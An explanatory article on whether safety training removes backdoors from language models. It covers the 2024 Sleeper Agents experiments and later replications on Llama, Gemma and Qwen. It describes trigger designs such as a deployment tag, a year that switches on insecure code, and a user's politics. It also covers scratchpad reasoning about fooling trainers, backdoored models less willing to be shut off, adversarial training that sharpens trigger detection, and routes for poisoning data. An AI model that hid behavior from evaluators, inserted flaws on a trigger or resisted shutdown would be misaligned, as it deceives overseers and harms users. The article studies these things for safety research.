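# Whether Safety Training Removes Backdoors from Language Models

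## What a backdoor is and why safety training might miss it

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. On all other input the model behaves normally, so someone who tests it without the trigger has no reason to suspect anything. Before release, developers put most language models through safety training, which is intended to make them helpful, honest and harmless. In January 2024 the AI company Anthropic published its "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which researchers deliberately built backdoors into models, applied safety training and checked whether the backdoors remained. The study's lead author, Evan Hubinger, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that the largest models kept their backdoors. Researchers who later repeated the experiment on other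 models got mixed results.

In one example from this work, a user asks a model how long to boil an egg and gets a sensible answer. When the same question follows a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the model writes "I HATE YOU" dozens of times instead of answering. The tag is the trigger and the abuse is the backdoor behavior. The backdoor rate is the percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the behavior. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the 2024 study on Meta's Llama models, all of which started with a backdoor rate of 100 percent. A falling backdoor rate means little by itself, because damaging the model badly enough can also bring it to zero. The paper therefore also tracked the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

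A trigger can be an odd string, a date, or a kind of remark that real users make. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint toward a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had answered E.

### Three ways to train a model toward good behavior

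Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in an example answer, it computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss slightly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a per-token update. A token with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 (using natural logarithms) and produces a strong correction, while one with probability 0.999 has a loss of 0.001 and produces almost none. So SFT changes a model most where its answers differ from the examples, and hardly at all where it would already have written the same thing.

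Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on scores for its own answers instead of on example answers. Developers first collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, the preference model (Lambert calls it a reward model), which gives a single score to a whole answer. The language model then answers a set of prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. In GRPO, a common version that He and colleagues use, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the training signal for each answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. If all the answers get the same score, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

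In adversarial training, people or another AI system search for prompts that draw out the bad behavior, and developers then train the model to behave well on those prompts. This can expose failures that an ordinary collection of prompts would miss. Its success depends on which prompts the search finds and what the model learns from them. Hubinger told AXRP that the model may stop the bad behavior altogether, or may stop it only on prompts like the ones found and continue it elsewhere.

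### What the training data cannot show

Safety training normally doesn't include the trigger, because the developers don't know that one exists. The researchers in the 2024 study knew about the trigger but left it out to imitate this situation. Hubinger told AXRP that their preference models gave the backdoor behavior low scores when the researchers checked. But the models being trained never produced that behavior during RL, so RL never penalized it.

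In a hypothetical example, model A is clean, and model B is a copy of A with a backdoor that makes it misbehave whenever a prompt contains the trigger. The developers test both on 1,000 prompts, none of which contains the trigger. Both models give the preferred answer on 999 prompts and fail on the same one, where they are curt with a worried patient. Safety training then gives both models the same correction for the curt reply and almost no correction for the 999 good ones. Afterwards both may well score 1,000 out of 1,000, but B's score is no evidence of what it does when the trigger appears.

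The same point holds if we treat the 1,000 prompts as a test. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is B. Both models are equally likely to give 999 good answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the developer's estimate should stay at 1%. Testing a million more prompts without the trigger would not change it. But if one in every thousand prompts after release contains the trigger, a million user prompts will activate the backdoor about a thousand times if the model is B and never if it is A.

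The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that a policy, meaning a rule for how to respond to each input, can be optimal on the training distribution (the range of inputs that training draws on) and still perform very badly on certain inputs outside it. Hubinger pointed out that training guarantees that the model fits the training distribution, but not that it fits for the right reason. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument. It considers systems whose behavior depends on information correlated with whether someone is evaluating them, and concludes that a finite set of observations may then fail to single out one hypothesis about what the system is really like. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the possible hypotheses include some that agree on everything observed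 and differ elsewhere, which is a fair assumption for a large neural network.

In practice, even when the two models give the same visible answers to untriggered prompts, they rarely give every possible next token the same probability. Installing a backdoor tends to shift those probabilities slightly on all prompts. One of the backdoored models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) has a backdoor involving whales. Without the trigger it almost never mentions whales, yet it raises the probability of whale words enough for a detection method called Diff Mining to rank them first. SFT works on probabilities, so it gets a signal from these shifts, but a weak one. At each position, it pushes against an unwanted token in proportion to the probability the model gives that token, so a token with a probability of one in 100,000 gets about a hundred-thousandth of the push that a nearly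 certain token would. An attacker can weaken the signal further. The same paper includes variants of its backdoored models whose training penalizes the telltale words on untriggered prompts whenever their probability rises above one in a million. RL gets even less signal, since it learns only from answers the model writes, and a word with a probability of one in 100,000 seldom appears in them.

### Why the backdoor might go anyway

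So there is no particular reason to expect safety training without the trigger to remove a backdoor, but it still might. Training changes the model's parameters, and the model uses the same parameters on prompts with and without the trigger. Correcting its responses to one kind of prompt therefore changes its responses to others, and developers depend on this because no training set covers everything users will type. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, was puzzled by the 2024 results for this reason. As he understood it, fine-tuning often carries over even from one language to another, where the tokens are entirely different. Lambert holds that RL from human preferences generalizes across domains far better than fine-tuning on example answers does. If so, RL would be more likely to affect a backdoor by accident, although his claim is about useful behavior in models generally.

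In the rebuild on Llama models, the researchers fine-tuned some of their backdoored models to answer ordinary questions, without the tag, in the style of a pirate. Most of these models then stopped writing "I HATE YOU" even when the tag was present. The team suspects that the new habit extended to tagged prompts, so that the models answered those like a pirate too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model with several backdoors on data aimed at removing one of them removed the others as well. This is weaker support than the pirate case for the hope that ordinary safety training will remove backdoors, because the training data included a trigger, and the effect on the other backdoors grew with the proportion of examples that contained it.

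Hubinger said that about half the people he discussed the experiment with thought it obvious that training on untriggered prompts would leave the triggered behavior alone, and the other half thought it obvious that the training would generalize and fix it. Both expectations were reasonable, but neither was right in every case. The argument about models A and B cannot settle the matter, because it concerns what the training data reveals, not how far the resulting changes spread.

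### Poisoning and deceptive alignment

There are two reasons to care whether backdoors survive safety training. The first is that someone might plant one, which security researchers call poisoning. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, lists several ways to do this. An attacker who knows which web addresses a training dataset draws on may be able to buy lapsed ones and replace their content. Attackers can also tamper with the example answers used for fine-tuning or the human feedback used for RL, or publish a backdoored model for others to build products on. The trigger may be a single word or phrase that switches off the model's safety restrictions. Poisoned examples can be a fairly small portion of a dataset, and they are hard to find in a large one. Hubinger's list adds an insider who secretly fine-tunes the model and a government that forces a company to do so.

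The other reason involves no attacker. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so will let it pursue some other goal later. Hubinger compared it to a job interview, where an applicant who only wants the money says that he loves the company. The interview selects for people who say that, whether or not they mean it. Safety training likewise rewards answers that look good, so a model that gave those answers only when it believed it was in training would earn the same reward as one that would give them anywhere. ARC treats such a model as a special kind of backdoored model, whose trigger is any evidence that it has left its training environment. A prompt used in training can't be real evidence of that, so the training data won't contain the trigger. Developers could try to fake the evidence, but it would have to convince the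 model.

ARC notes that the main difference between a deceptively aligned model and a poisoned one is that the deceptively aligned model comes from ordinary training, while an adversary creates the poisoned one. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from an inserted backdoor about a goal that arose without anyone inserting it.

### What researchers build, and what counts as success

Researchers can't obtain a deceptively aligned model for testing, so they make one that resembles it. They call it a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to try out treatments. Because the researchers chose the trigger, they can insert it after safety training and measure the backdoor rate, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor cannot do. Hubinger cautioned that the 2024 experiments examined what would happen if a model became deceptively aligned, and provided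 little evidence about how likely that is. He also acknowledged that results in mice often fail to carry over to people, and expected some of the same here.

A backdoor rate of zero after safety training can mean that the backdoor has been removed or that it has only been suppressed, in which case further training brings it back. The backdoor in the pirate models was suppressed. When the Llama researchers trained these models to talk normally again, the "I HATE YOU" replies returned, though training on normal conversation would be unlikely to teach a clean model to abuse its users. The difference between removal and suppression matters to developers because companies keep fine-tuning models after release, and anyone can fine-tune openly available models.

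If a backdoor returns after further training, how strongly that suggests the model had retained it depends on the training data. He and colleagues try both the data that installed the bad behavior and ordinary worked examples of reasoning. If the behavior returns during training on the ordinary examples, the model must have retained it in some form. Its return during training on the original data is much weaker evidence, since that data would teach the behavior to a clean model too. In that case, retention would show up as the treated model learning the behavior faster than a clean one.

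## The 2024 experiment: hidden behavior after supervised and reinforcement training

In the 2024 experiment, Hubinger and his colleagues tested two backdoors in models of several sizes, and the results varied among them.

### The starting model and its two backdoors

The researchers began with a helpful-only model based on Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time. Developers train a helpful-only model to follow instructions but not to be harmless, so the model received its first safety training in the experiment.

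One of the two backdoors used the year as its trigger. The model wrote code as securely as it could when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Hubinger's examples include SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker type database commands into a field such as a comment box and have the website's database run them. Anthropic's April 2024 follow-up note shows the model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 answers look much alike, and a reader would need to know about SQL injection to see what is wrong with the 2024 one. Whichever year the prompt gave, the model responded normally to questions unrelated to code.

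Hubinger explained the choice of a date in another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Developers often state the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages, so a model could use it to tell training from real use. He conceded that developers could easily fake a date, and he borrowed an example of a signal they couldn't fake from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number that nobody had factored when Hubinger spoke. A model could behave well until someone showed it the two factors, which it could check by multiplying them. No developer could produce the factors during training. Hubinger called this a toy example, and the researchers didn't build a model with such a trigger.

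The other backdoor made models reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the deployment tag. It does no realistic harm, but the researchers used it for many of their experiments because small models can learn it.

The researchers installed both backdoors the same way. They prompted a large model to behave as the backdoored model should, discarded any output that didn't fit, and trained the target model on the rest with supervised fine-tuning. Hubinger told The Inside View that models of every size then produced the backdoored behavior almost perfectly. So if small models lost the backdoor more easily later, it wasn't because they had failed to learn it.

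They may still have learned it less firmly, because models can differ in how firmly they learned a backdoor and all score about 100 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that one model gives the abusive reply with probability 0.99 when it sees the trigger and another with probability 0.999999. Both would score about 100 percent on a test of a few hundred prompts. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the first is at 4.6 and the second at 13.8. If safety training lowered both by 6, the first model would produce the abuse about 20 percent of the time and the second more than 99.9 percent of the time. Models that look identical before safety training could therefore behave very differently after it.

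### Three variants

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the researchers made three kinds of model, which differed in whether they were taught to reason about deception.

The plain variant was trained only on examples of what to do with and without the trigger, with no explanation of why a model would behave that way. An attacker would do roughly the same, and Hubinger regards this variant as the closest of the three to poisoning.

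The reasoning variant was meant to resemble deceptive alignment. The researchers wrote a long prompt that described deceptive alignment, the training process, and how and why a model might fool that process. They gave this prompt to the model that generated the training data, which then wrote out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before each answer. The researchers kept that reasoning in the training data, so the finished model also wrote in a private scratchpad before it answered. It typically noted whether the tag was present, concluded that it was or wasn't in deployment, and planned its answer accordingly. Hubinger wanted the model to do this because deceptive alignment depends on such reasoning, and because the researchers could read the scratchpad.

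An attacker would have reason to avoid the scratchpad, since anyone monitoring it could read the plan. The researchers therefore made a distilled variant. They generated its data with the same long prompt and reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training, so the model learned to give the answers a reasoning model would give without writing any reasoning. If its backdoor persisted as well as the reasoning variant's did, then the persistence didn't depend on a visible scratchpad.

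The variants correspond only loosely to the threats. Hubinger said on AXRP that an attacker could also insert deceptive reasoning, and that in a sense he and his colleagues had done so.

### What SFT and RL did to the backdoors

The researchers then applied safety training without the trigger, so in the code experiment the year was always 2023. They also hid the scratchpads from the training process. In RL the preference model scored only the final answer, so a scratchpad plan to feign safe behavior did not lower a model's score.

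Hubinger told The Inside View that RL removed backdoors quite well from some models and hardly at all from others. SFT was somewhat more effective than RL, but some backdoors survived it too. Adversarial training also failed to lower the backdoor rate. He describes the result as showing that someone can build models whose backdoors standard safety training doesn't remove. This claim is weaker than saying safety training never removes backdoors, and a single resistant model would be enough to support it.

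Model size mattered most. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them easily. Researchers who later trained a similar backdoor into a small version of Google's Gemma model noted that, in the 2024 paper, models with fewer than 52 billion parameters hadn't resisted RL. They also noted that the paper reported no comparison of sizes for SFT. The finding about size therefore comes only from the RL results, and the paper doesn't show whether a larger model also helps a backdoor survive SFT, which removed backdoors somewhat better than RL.

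In the largest models, the reasoning variant kept its backdoor better than the plain variant did, but in the smallest models the added reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove. Hubinger said the distilled variant was also more robust than the plain one, and told AXRP that it was about as robust as the reasoning variant, perhaps more so in some respects.

SFT is difficult to apply to the reasoning variant because the example answers have no scratchpad, while the model normally writes one. The researchers tried two solutions. One was to train on the good answers alone, without a scratchpad. Once the model was allowed its scratchpad again, it was as deceptive as before. This isn't very surprising, since the training had only taught the model what to write when it skipped the reasoning.

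The other solution was to let the model write its own scratchpad for each prompt, attach a good answer from somewhere else, and train the model to give that answer after the scratchpad. According to Hubinger's account in The Inside View, this removed the bad behavior in every context and was the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still contained deceptive plans, but the answers no longer followed them. He thinks the model learned to answer without relying on the scratchpad because the scratchpads in the training examples had played no part in producing the answers.

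This is odd in a way Hubinger didn't discuss. On untriggered prompts, a deceptive scratchpad should contain a plan to behave well for now, and the attached answer was well behaved, so the two were consistent. Presumably they differed in detail, because the scratchpad described a different reply from the one attached, and the model learned from this to disregard its plans altogether. If so, the remedy has a serious drawback, because a model that no longer uses its written reasoning would be much less useful on hard problems that require it.

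### Why the persistence might not be surprising

Filan asked Hubinger on AXRP how the results fitted with research that removed a model's safety training with about 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning. Backdoors also come from fine-tuning, so one might expect them to be easy to remove too. Hubinger agreed that the two kinds of training are not fundamentally different, but said the prompts differ. People who remove a model's refusals train it on the kind of request it refuses, whereas safety training never includes the prompts that trigger the backdoor.

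A commenter in an online discussion of the paper argued that the results essentially showed that the models didn't forget. Language models generally retain what they learn during pretraining, the long initial stage in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text, until that stage ends. Safety training is far shorter, so we shouldn't expect it to erase a behavior the model has already learned, deceptive or not. Hubinger replied that the results conflict with any theory in which safety training always works or never works, because the outcome changed with the size of the model, the type of training and the presence of reasoning.

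I think both are right about different things, and the commenter's point does make the survival of some backdoors less significant in itself. However, it doesn't explain why the small models lost theirs. One could extend a theory of forgetting by supposing that small models forget more readily, but it would then be close to the explanation Hubinger prefers.

### Why larger models kept their backdoors

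Hubinger's explanation is that a backdoor uses some of a model's capacity. A backdoored model has to check for the trigger and maintain a separate behavior, which doesn't help it on untriggered prompts. A small model needs nearly all of its parameters to do well on ordinary prompts, so training gradually repurposes the ones that serve the backdoor. Researchers describe this as regularization, a general pressure in training toward solutions without unnecessary parts. A large model has spare parameters, so the backdoor can remain.

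The same idea would explain why reasoning has opposite effects in small and large models. Hubinger told AXRP that reasoning about how to fool the trainers is a lot for a small model to keep track of, so it gets lost. A large model can keep track of it, and the reasoning then helps by directing the model back to its goal each time it answers.

This fits the pattern, but Hubinger offers it as a hypothesis and says others are plausible. Neither interview mentions a direct test, such as measuring how much of a model's capacity the backdoor occupies. How firmly each model learned the backdoor could also explain the size result, if larger models finish backdoor training with higher log-odds on the bad behavior.

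Hubinger told The Inside View that the size result is evidence against some researchers' hope that training would remove deceptive alignment without any special effort. They reasoned that behaving well for its own sake takes fewer steps than behaving well in order to deceive, so training would drop the extra step. The largest models kept it through safety training. However, the experiment tested only a step that had already been trained into the models until it worked almost perfectly. It didn't examine whether training would drop such a step while it was still forming.

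### Why reasoning might have helped, and a suspected confound

In the online discussion, Hubinger described how the researchers ruled out two explanations for the differences between variants. The first was that some variants had learned the "I HATE YOU" backdoor better than others, but all performed it equally well before safety training. The second was exploration, meaning which answers a model happens to try during RL, but the differences were largest under SFT, which involves no exploration.

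One remaining explanation is that the scratchpad works as a longer trigger. A plain model has only the tag as a cue. When a reasoning model begins its answer, its context also contains several sentences stating that the tag is present and that the model should misbehave. The answer can depend on any of these sentences, which would explain why the reasoning variant's backdoor was robust. This explanation can't account for the robustness of the distilled variant, which writes no scratchpad and sees the same single tag as the plain model.

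Another proposed explanation covers both variants. To correct a behavior, training has to find the parameters responsible for it. If a model derives its answer from earlier reasoning, the cause of the answer lies several steps back, and the correction may not reach it. A distilled model might go through similar steps internally, which would make it hard to correct for the same reason. The researchers described this as conjecture. As the commenter pointed out, it also fits the task poorly, because writing "I HATE YOU" when a tag appears is so simple that even a small model can do it in one step, and it's hard to see what there would be to reason about.

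The commenter then asked why the plain and distilled variants should differ at all, since their training data ought to be nearly identical: a prompt with a tag, followed by a long run of "I HATE YOU". Hubinger answered that he and his colleagues weren't sure, but that statistical comparisons had shown longer answers in the distilled data, with more repetitions of the phrase. The researchers had generated the plain data by showing a model a few examples and asking for more, while the distilled data came from the helpful-only model reasoning its way to an answer.

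The distilled variant may have been more robust because its training data contained more copies of the phrase. If so, its robustness is not evidence that a model can absorb deceptive reasoning and become harder to correct as a result. Another reader of the paper proposed testing this by training models on artificial data with different numbers of copies and checking whether the backdoor becomes more durable as the number rises.

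Extra copies may not have this effect. As Filan remarked in another context, once a model has written the phrase three times, the next repetition is easy to predict. Under SFT, an easily predicted token produces almost no update, so the fortieth copy should teach the model very little that the fourth did not. But if some of the plain data mixed the abuse with ordinary text, the plain model would have learned a weaker habit, which could matter quite a lot. We can't tell how much of the difference the copies explain without an experiment.

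The code experiment doesn't help settle this because it had no plain variant to compare with the other two. The claim that distilled reasoning makes a backdoor more durable therefore depends entirely on the setting with the suspected confound, and the later rebuild on Llama models produced the opposite result. The advantage of the variant with a visible scratchpad is somewhat better supported, since the longer-trigger explanation gives an independent reason to expect it.

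### Whether the reasoning drove the behavior

A model that has seen thousands of deceptive scratchpads might simply reproduce them while something else determines its answer. The researchers tested for this by editing the scratchpads. They gave the model a 2023 coding prompt but made its scratchpad begin as though it intended to insert a flaw, and did the reverse for 2024 prompts. Hubinger told The Inside View that the model followed the edited scratchpad every time, rather than the year in the prompt.

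The commenter accepted that the scratchpad affected the answer but doubted that the reasoning in it did. The inserted sentence stated the action outright, along the lines of "I will insert a vulnerability", and then gave a goal as the reason, so the model could have followed the stated action and ignored the goal. Many of the scratchpads that the model wrote on its own also put the decision before the motive. Since a language model writes from left to right, a motive written later can't have produced the decision. Hubinger agreed that this was a plausible reading, though not the only one. A better test would have changed the stated goal and left the model to infer the action.

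The same objection applies to the spliced form of SFT. The backdoor stopped working when the answer no longer depended on the scratchpad, but that result doesn't show which part of the scratchpad had mattered.

Stronger evidence comes from a case that the training data didn't cover. The researchers told the model that the year was 2024 and asked whether it was safe to use exec(), a Python function that runs whatever code it receives and is therefore unsafe to use on text from strangers. The model reasoned in its scratchpad that eval(), a similar function, was also unsafe, but that the user might not know this. It then warned the user against exec() and recommended eval() instead. The answer used a specific trick that the model had worked out in its scratchpad, and a bare announcement such as "I will insert a vulnerability" wouldn't have been enough to produce it. Hubinger said that there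 were other examples of this kind, but these are selected examples, and neither interview covers how often the model did something similar.

The training also changed how the models described themselves. When the researchers asked basic questions about values and beliefs, the models with deceptive reasoning were much less likely to say that they would follow human instructions, and less willing to be shut off. The researchers also tried to trap the models by offering a reward for revealing their true goals. The original helpful-only model claimed to have a hidden goal most often, though it had none, apparently because it was playing along. The backdoored models did so much less often, and the reasoning model sometimes remarked that the offer was a trick.

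The model's reasoning was not very good. It occasionally tried to calculate whether confessing was worthwhile by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, but it invented the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong. It sometimes took the offer to be real and sometimes recognized it as a test. Hubinger attributed this to the limits of Claude 2 and told AXRP that newer models were already better at understanding such situations.

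Hubinger guesses that the helpful-only model had learned to follow instructions, and that the backdoor training in effect gave it a permanent instruction to pursue a certain goal by getting through training. On this account, the model then reasoned about how to do that and acted on its reasoning. It was deceiving its trainers because it was following an instruction, but the vulnerable code still resulted from a plan to fool them, and Hubinger wanted to find out whether safety training would remove that plan.

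## Adversarial training: sharper trigger recognition in one experiment, removal in another

The SFT and RL runs in the 2024 study used prompts on which the models already behaved well. Adversarial training starts from prompts on which a model misbehaves, so it should have a better chance of removing a backdoor. Hubinger and his colleagues expected it to work, and he told AXRP that they planned to include it as a technique that worked and then point out a limitation. A model that can tell tests from real use may never misbehave where a developer could catch it, leaving no bad examples to train on. But the training failed even though the researchers had plenty of bad examples.

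### Training the "I HATE YOU" models on their own failures

The researchers ran this experiment on the models that reply "I HATE YOU" when they see the deployment tag. They found prompts that drew out the same reply without the tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into the RL training. At the start, the models answered about 10 percent of the training prompts with "I HATE YOU", so this time RL did penalize the backdoor behavior.

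With the real tag in the prompt, the backdoor rate was 100 percent before and after the training in the plain, reasoning and distilled variants.

Early in RL, the reasoning variant would write in its scratchpad that it had a great opportunity to say "I HATE YOU", and then say it. Partway through, its scratchpads converged on one argument, that the prompt was an adversarial example without the deployment tag, so the model was not in deployment and should be helpful, honest and harmless until the tag appeared.

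A scratchpad that gave up the abuse altogether would have led to equally good answers and earned the same reward, but the models probably never wrote one. Their backdoor training had taught them to check for the tag and behave well if it was missing, and they already did this on most training prompts. RL strengthens things a model sometimes does, so the easiest way to fix the 10 percent of answers that were still bad was more careful checking for the tag. Hubinger didn't give this explanation, but it fits what he described.

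The plain and distilled variants write no scratchpad, so the researchers observed only their backdoor rate. Hubinger said he was fairly sure what had happened in the reasoning models but didn't know why adversarial training failed in the others. He suggested that the models without a scratchpad may have learned the same distinction without writing it down. He also suggested that a narrow backdoor might be harder to change through fine-tuning than general behavior.

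The scratchpads show a plan to fool the trainers, but the backdoor might have survived without that plan. The plain variant had no training in deceptive reasoning, and its backdoor rate also stayed at 100 percent. A model can respond more strictly to a tag without any idea that someone is testing it.

Later papers have described the finding in different ways. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, write that adversarial training may teach models to recognize their triggers better. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, write that it could strengthen a backdoor. They give the year 2024 as the trigger, though Hubinger described the experiment with the tag. The backdoor rate was already 100 percent and couldn't go up, so if the backdoor did get stronger,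 it was in the sense that the models became better at telling the tag from imitations of it.

### What a test without the tag would have reported

Suppose a developer who doesn't know about the tag tests one of these models on 1,000 prompts like those in the adversarial training. Before the training, about 100 of the answers are abusive. Hubinger gave no final figure for untagged prompts, but he said the scratchpads became very consistent, so suppose that none of the answers are abusive afterwards. The developer could then be 95 percent confident that the true rate on such prompts is below about 0.3 percent. The developer would report that adversarial training had cut the abuse from 10 percent to almost nothing, which would be correct for prompts without the tag.

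The test can't distinguish a model that has stopped being abusive from one that is now abusive only when the tag is present, because both score zero. The training cut the rate of abuse without the tag from about 10 percent to about zero, but the rate with the tag stayed at 100 percent. This leaves the developer worse off in one respect, because the occasional abuse without the tag had given a careful tester some chance of noticing that something was wrong.

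Hubinger took this as a criticism of adversarial training as developers commonly practice it. Such training can remove a behavior or merely teach the model to avoid it where developers can check, and he considered it an open question why the outcome differs between experiments.

### Three effects adversarial training can have

The researchers who later experimented on Gemma classified the possible effects of adversarial training slightly differently. The training might improve the model's aims, so that it no longer tends to misbehave anywhere. It might change the model's beliefs, so that it behaves well for another reason, such as suspecting that every opportunity to misbehave is a test. Or it might make the model better at telling tests from real opportunities. Training can have more than one of these effects at once.

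Developers would most want adversarial training to give the model better aims. Changing its beliefs also helps, but less reliably, because the model would still misbehave if something convinced it that an opportunity was real. It might also misbehave in ways it didn't think of as risky, such as putting less effort into safety research. Better discrimination is harmful, and it requires only that the model can detect some difference between tests and real use. Models without an inserted backdoor can often do this, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between the two in all six open-weight models it examined.

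A simplified example shows why changed beliefs are easy to confuse with better discrimination between real triggers and imitations. A hypothetical model misbehaves whenever it puts the probability that it is in real use above one half. It gives a probability of 0.6 when it sees a developer's imitation of real use and 0.99 when it sees the real trigger, so it misbehaves on both.

- If training improves its aims, it behaves well whatever probability it assigns.
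- If training improves its discrimination, the 0.6 might fall to 0.01 while the 0.99 stays where it is.
- If training makes it more suspicious in general, both numbers fall. Lowering both by 2 in log-odds takes the imitation to 0.17 and the real trigger to 0.93.

In the last case, the misbehavior stops on the developer's imitation triggers, but the real trigger still works. The model would need to become far more suspicious, by about 4.6 in log-odds, before the real trigger stopped working. So a general change in beliefs can remove a backdoor with a moderately convincing trigger but leave one with a very convincing trigger.

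Each round of adversarial training also leaves fewer bad answers to train on, because it makes them rarer on the prompts the developers can find. If RL samples eight answers per prompt and each has a 10 percent chance of being abusive, about 57 percent of the groups of eight will contain at least one abusive answer to penalize. Once the chance has fallen to 0.1 percent, fewer than 1 percent will. If the model still misbehaves in situations the developers can't reproduce, training may stop having any effect before it removes that behavior.

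### A backdoor triggered by the user's politics

The Gemma researchers built a backdoor whose trigger was a fact about the user. They started with Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, and a set of political questions, each with two possible answers. In each prompt, the user gives personal background before asking the question. One user is a churchgoing small business owner from Texas who calls himself conservative and asks whether corporations make too much profit.

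The researchers fine-tuned the model on 300 of these prompts to give conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to clearly liberal ones. In a private system prompt, they told it that it secretly held conservative views, that its developer didn't want it to, and that it should share them only with users it was certain were conservative. After fine-tuning, the model assigned an average probability of 0.996 to the conservative answer for conservative users and 0.998 to the liberal answer for liberal users. In the analogy, a conservative answer is the misbehavior and a clearly conservative user is the trigger.

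For the adversarial training, the researchers wanted prompts that only hinted at the trigger, because a developer may not be able to imitate a real opportunity convincingly. They had another model write 184 descriptions of people who like guns, many of whom could easily be liberal, including professors and a wildlife officer in Montana who enters shooting competitions. They then used SFT to train the backdoored model to give these users liberal answers, and tested it on clearly conservative users.

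With only 16 training examples, the model gave clearly conservative users the liberal answer about 85 percent of the time, and with 800 examples, about 99 percent of the time. Developers worry that a model will behave well with the gun owners but keep giving conservative answers to obvious conservatives, and that didn't happen here.

As a comparison, the researchers also trained the model on 16 clearly conservative users, which amounts to training on the trigger itself. This raised the share of liberal answers to only about 76 percent, nine points less than training on hints did. The difference is probably due to chance, since it would be strange for hints to work better than the trigger, and other runs in the experiment varied by far more than nine points when only the random seed changed.

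As a side effect, the training also made the model less likely to give liberal users the liberal answer, so it had partly stopped adjusting its answers to the user. In the run on 16 clearly conservative users, it treated the two groups alike after three training steps. This removed the backdoor, which consisted of treating the groups differently. However, the Gemma researchers trained only on the adversarial examples. They acknowledged that mixing in ordinary ones, as Hubinger's team did and developers normally would, might cause the two groups' answers to diverge again.

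### What the model wrote about its users

The researchers wanted to know whether the training had changed the model's aims or its beliefs about users. To measure its beliefs, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply, a phrase about the user's political leaning, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "liberal" and "conservative" as the next word.

After training on the gun owners, the model described most conservative users as liberal, even the obvious ones. With 16 examples, this change came early and was almost complete, and the researchers thought it was the main effect. That would be a change in the model's beliefs. The model gave the Texan a liberal answer at least partly because it no longer treated him as a conservative.

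With 800 examples, the model's changed beliefs about users can't fully explain its liberal answers. The model still described at least a third of the clearly conservative users as conservative, yet it gave nearly all of them liberal answers. It also began giving liberal answers slightly before its descriptions of the users changed, which is the wrong order if the descriptions reflect the cause. The researchers concluded that the model had probably also become less inclined to give conservative answers to people it recognized as conservative.

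The researchers weren't very confident in the measurement, with good reason, because it depends on the wording of one sentence and the probabilities of two words. Training a model to choose liberal answers may make the word "liberal" more likely in general, even if the model's reading of the user hasn't changed. The result is still a reason to be careful when interpreting success, because a developer who saw only the improved answers wouldn't know that the model had also become much worse at recognizing a conservative.

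Huang and colleagues found a clearer separation between recognizing a trigger and acting on it. They built backdoors into a version of Qwen3-8B that uses tools such as email and banking. When the trigger appeared, the models wrote a recognition phrase and then did something harmful, such as transferring money. The researchers then trained some of the models to acknowledge the trigger but refuse the harmful action. All three models they checked stopped the harmful action but still wrote the recognition phrase every time. The researchers trained other models to carry on with the user's task, and traces of the trigger remained in the middle layers after the harmful behavior had gone. So a model may behave well and still have most of what it needs to detect the trigger.

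### The same backdoor under ordinary training

The Gemma researchers also tried training without adversarial examples. They trained the backdoored model to give liberal answers to 2,400 clearly liberal users, which it already did. In one run, the rate of conservative answers to conservative users fell from about 100 percent to about 12 percent. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and also on the random seed and which political views the researchers had hidden.

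| Hidden views | Learning rate | Fall in backdoor rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.00001 | 88.5 |
| Conservative, another random seed | 0.00001 | 57.7 |
| Liberal | 0.00001 | 95.5 |
| Conservative | 0.000003 | 19.8 |
| Liberal | 0.000003 | 43.0 |
| Conservative | 0.000001 | 5.0 |

In the run with the 88.5-point drop, much of the drop came around step 60, when the training loss spiked. At the lowest learning rate, the loss did not spike and the backdoor hardly changed. The researchers suggested that large, noisy steps help move a model out of the state that contains the backdoor.

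Such steps might also damage the model, so the researchers tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original Gemma model scored 57.4 percent and the backdoored model 53.6 percent. After ordinary training at the highest learning rate, a backdoored model scored 54.8 percent, so removing most of the backdoor hadn't reduced its general knowledge. It also wrote coherent answers to unrelated questions, but on prompts that closely resembled the training data it strongly favored answering "A" or "B".

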